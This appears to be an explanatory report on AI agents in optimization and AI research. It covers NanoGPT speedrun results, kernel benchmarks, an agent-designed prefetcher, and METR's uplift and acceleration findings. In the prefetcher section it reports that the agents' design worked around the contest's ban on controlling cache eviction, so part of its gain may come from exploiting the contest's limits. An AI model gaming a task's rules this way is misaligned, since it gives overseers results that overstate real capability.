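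In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the speedrun for about two weeks. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 GPU hours. The 2% improvement over the human baseline is a success for the agents, but it isn't clear that it was worth that much compute.

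A later experiment covers 153 runs by 18 models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best validated result and how much of the gap to the human record it closed. These are six of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Days taken | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
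| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 26.8% |

The percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Fable 5's best result is far better than the record Opus 4.7 set in May, but it falls short of the human record because that record has improved. Claims that agents have beaten the human record on a public contest can therefore be out of date. The people who set the newer record may have used AI, as some contestants on the main speedrun have.

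Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that over the following week. A one-day test would have missed half of its improvement and ranked Sonnet 5 above Opus 4.8, which later overtook it by a wide margin. But time alone doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-5.6 Sol closed less of the gap in 6.1 days than Opus 5 did in 2.9.

These are each model's best results, so they are closer to what an agent can do with several attempts than to what a user should expect from a single attempt.

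### What the experts still contribute

Agents write faster kernels when an expert tells them how to design the kernel. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tested five models on 26 tasks on Nvidia's B200 GPU, with and without expert guidance on the design. The guidance raised the number of correct kernels from 121 to 128 out of 130. Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got every task right both times, and guidance raised their average speedup by about 47%, from 1.69 to 2.49.

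The models did not fully implement the experts' designs. Their code scored 70 out of 100 for following the designs, compared with 57 without guidance, so a fuller implementation would probably run faster. Still, these models benefited from expert advice far more clearly than o4-mini did from written plans on GSO in 2025.

Experts can also contribute by building a system around the agents. DuoDiscover, a framework from researchers at Google and several universities, lets many agents search in parallel and uses quick approximate tests to decide which ideas are worth a slower one. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted it to design part of a processor and called the adapted system DuoArchitect.

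The part is a prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need next and fetches it early. This can hide the delay of reading from memory, but a bad prefetcher wastes bandwidth and pushes useful data out of the cache. The task comes from the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, a 2026 contest in which people designed prefetchers for a simulated processor. Although this is hardware design, it has the same form as software optimization, with an existing design to improve, rules to follow and a measured speed.

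A full evaluation of one design takes more than a day, so Kon and colleagues used three stages:

| Stage | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests that the agents customize themselves | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 |
| Short simulations of a public set of workloads | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Full official evaluation, including held-out workloads | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

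Running the full evaluation on all 19,800 designs, one after another, would have taken more than 50 years. The search took about 13 days.

The agents' best design made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the contest's baseline. The winning human design, BertiGO, gained 3.5%, and an earlier agent system, ArchAgent v2, gained 3.9%. The agents had never seen 79% of the single-core workloads in the final test, so overfitting can't easily explain a lead this large.

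The comparison with BertiGO still favors the agents in one respect, because they searched after the contest, when eight human entries were already public. An automatic check rejected exact copies of those entries but couldn't stop an agent from borrowing ideas from them. The winning design starts from two prefetchers that people invented, Berti and Pythia, and adds other known methods. Much of its advantage comes from coordinating them across three levels of cache.

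People did much of the work that made the search possible. Kon and colleagues changed about 1,800 lines of DuoDiscover's code, hid the official scores from the agents, and wrote checks for storage limits and forbidden operations. They also had to find a quick test that would rank designs correctly. Using the eight human entries, they found that shorter simulations mostly preserved the full ranking, but simulating fewer workloads picked a different winner. A test that ranked designs incorrectly could have led the agents to spend 13 days improving the wrong ones.

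The researchers' choice of problem may have helped too. They ran the search on processors with smaller caches to see how much cache a good prefetcher could replace. The design from the run with the smallest caches performed best at every cache size. On the full-size processor it gained 9.2%, compared with 7.1% and 8.0% for designs from two runs with larger caches. Kon and colleagues think a large cache hides wasteful prefetching, so a small one forces the agents to fix it. That is plausible, but with three runs the difference could also be luck.

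The contest doesn't let a prefetcher control which data the cache throws out. The agents' design gets around this by requesting data that is already in the cache, which makes the cache treat it as recently used and keep it longer. Kon and colleagues consider this a legitimate insight, and it helps on workloads the agents never saw. On a real chip, though, an engineer could change the cache's replacement rule directly, so part of the gain may come from working around the contest's limits.

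When the researchers halved the largest cache, the design still finished 0.9% ahead, on average, of the baseline with full-size caches. When they halved two levels of cache, it finished 6.2% behind, and 17% behind on graph workloads running on four cores.

Specialist teams also build systems that write GPU kernels. *FastKernels* (2026) cites KDA (kernel design agents), from MIT's Han Lab. KDA entered the full-agent track of a kernel contest at the 2026 MLSys conference. According to Lin and colleagues, the contest's tasks were for the B200 GPU and included sparse attention, in which a model compares only some of the words in a text.

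Results from such systems sometimes rest on very few tasks. *KernelArc* reports speedups against SOL-ExecBench's public leaderboard, but because of cost and limited access it covers only four of the benchmark's 235 tasks, one from each category. It presents these as case studies and doesn't use them to estimate how often the system would win. Amazon's lead on three of the four leaderboards is much stronger evidence.

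### People working with agents

Most professionals will use an agent rather than compete with one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new way to measure how much agents help people. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further).

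People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment strengthens this comparison, because in ordinary work the best engineers may also be the first to adopt the newest model.

The figure compares two models, not people with and without AI, so the total benefit of using Fable 5 could be much larger. It counts only active human time, leaving out the cost of the models and any time the agent worked alone. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports.

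Saving almost half the time doesn't mean the final script was almost twice as fast. Gains usually shrink as work goes on, as they do in Anthropic's estimates for its kernel task. If progress on the fine-tuning script slowed in the same way, the two groups' final scripts may have differed only modestly in speed.

Google tried a different division of labor, in which the agent worked overnight and people reviewed its changes afterward. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, gave the model 11 hours to find bottlenecks in Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework with nearly 800 source files and 17,000 unit tests. Reviewers rejected four of the optimizations, and Google shipped two others. One of the shipped changes cut the time to prepare a long session in memory by about 40%, and the other made the first import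 of the software 21% faster.

The post was part of the model's launch, so Google had a reason to choose a good example. Even so, reviewers rejected two thirds of the optimizations it describes. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun judged about 70% of the contributions from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 good enough to merge. In both cases, experts had to decide which gains were worth having, which takes time that benchmarks don't measure.

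### Can agents automate AI research?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has studied this question using a test called InnovationEval. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "No", but describes the evidence as early.

METR found that models match skilled people on optimization tasks, but it thinks Mythos 5.2 probably can't fully automate AI research. An optimization task begins after somebody has chosen the program, the measure of success and the tests. Researchers have to make those choices themselves, and then decide whether an unexpected result is a discovery or a mistake.

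Success rates also matter more in a long project. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting each of five consecutive steps right, it completes the whole project only about 3% of the time. With a reliable test after every step, the agent could notice each failure and try again, which is how it succeeds at optimization, but without such tests it may build the next step on an error.

Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

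Agents can still speed up research a great deal without automating it. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to programs. Suppose half of a research team's work is optimization and other tasks with quick feedback, and agents make that half ten times faster. The team as a whole then works

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast, although people still do the other half. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the team's pace until they could also help with the rest.

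METR's estimate for Anthropic is about this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which suggests that the slower half of the work in the example may not stay slow. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away.

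Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
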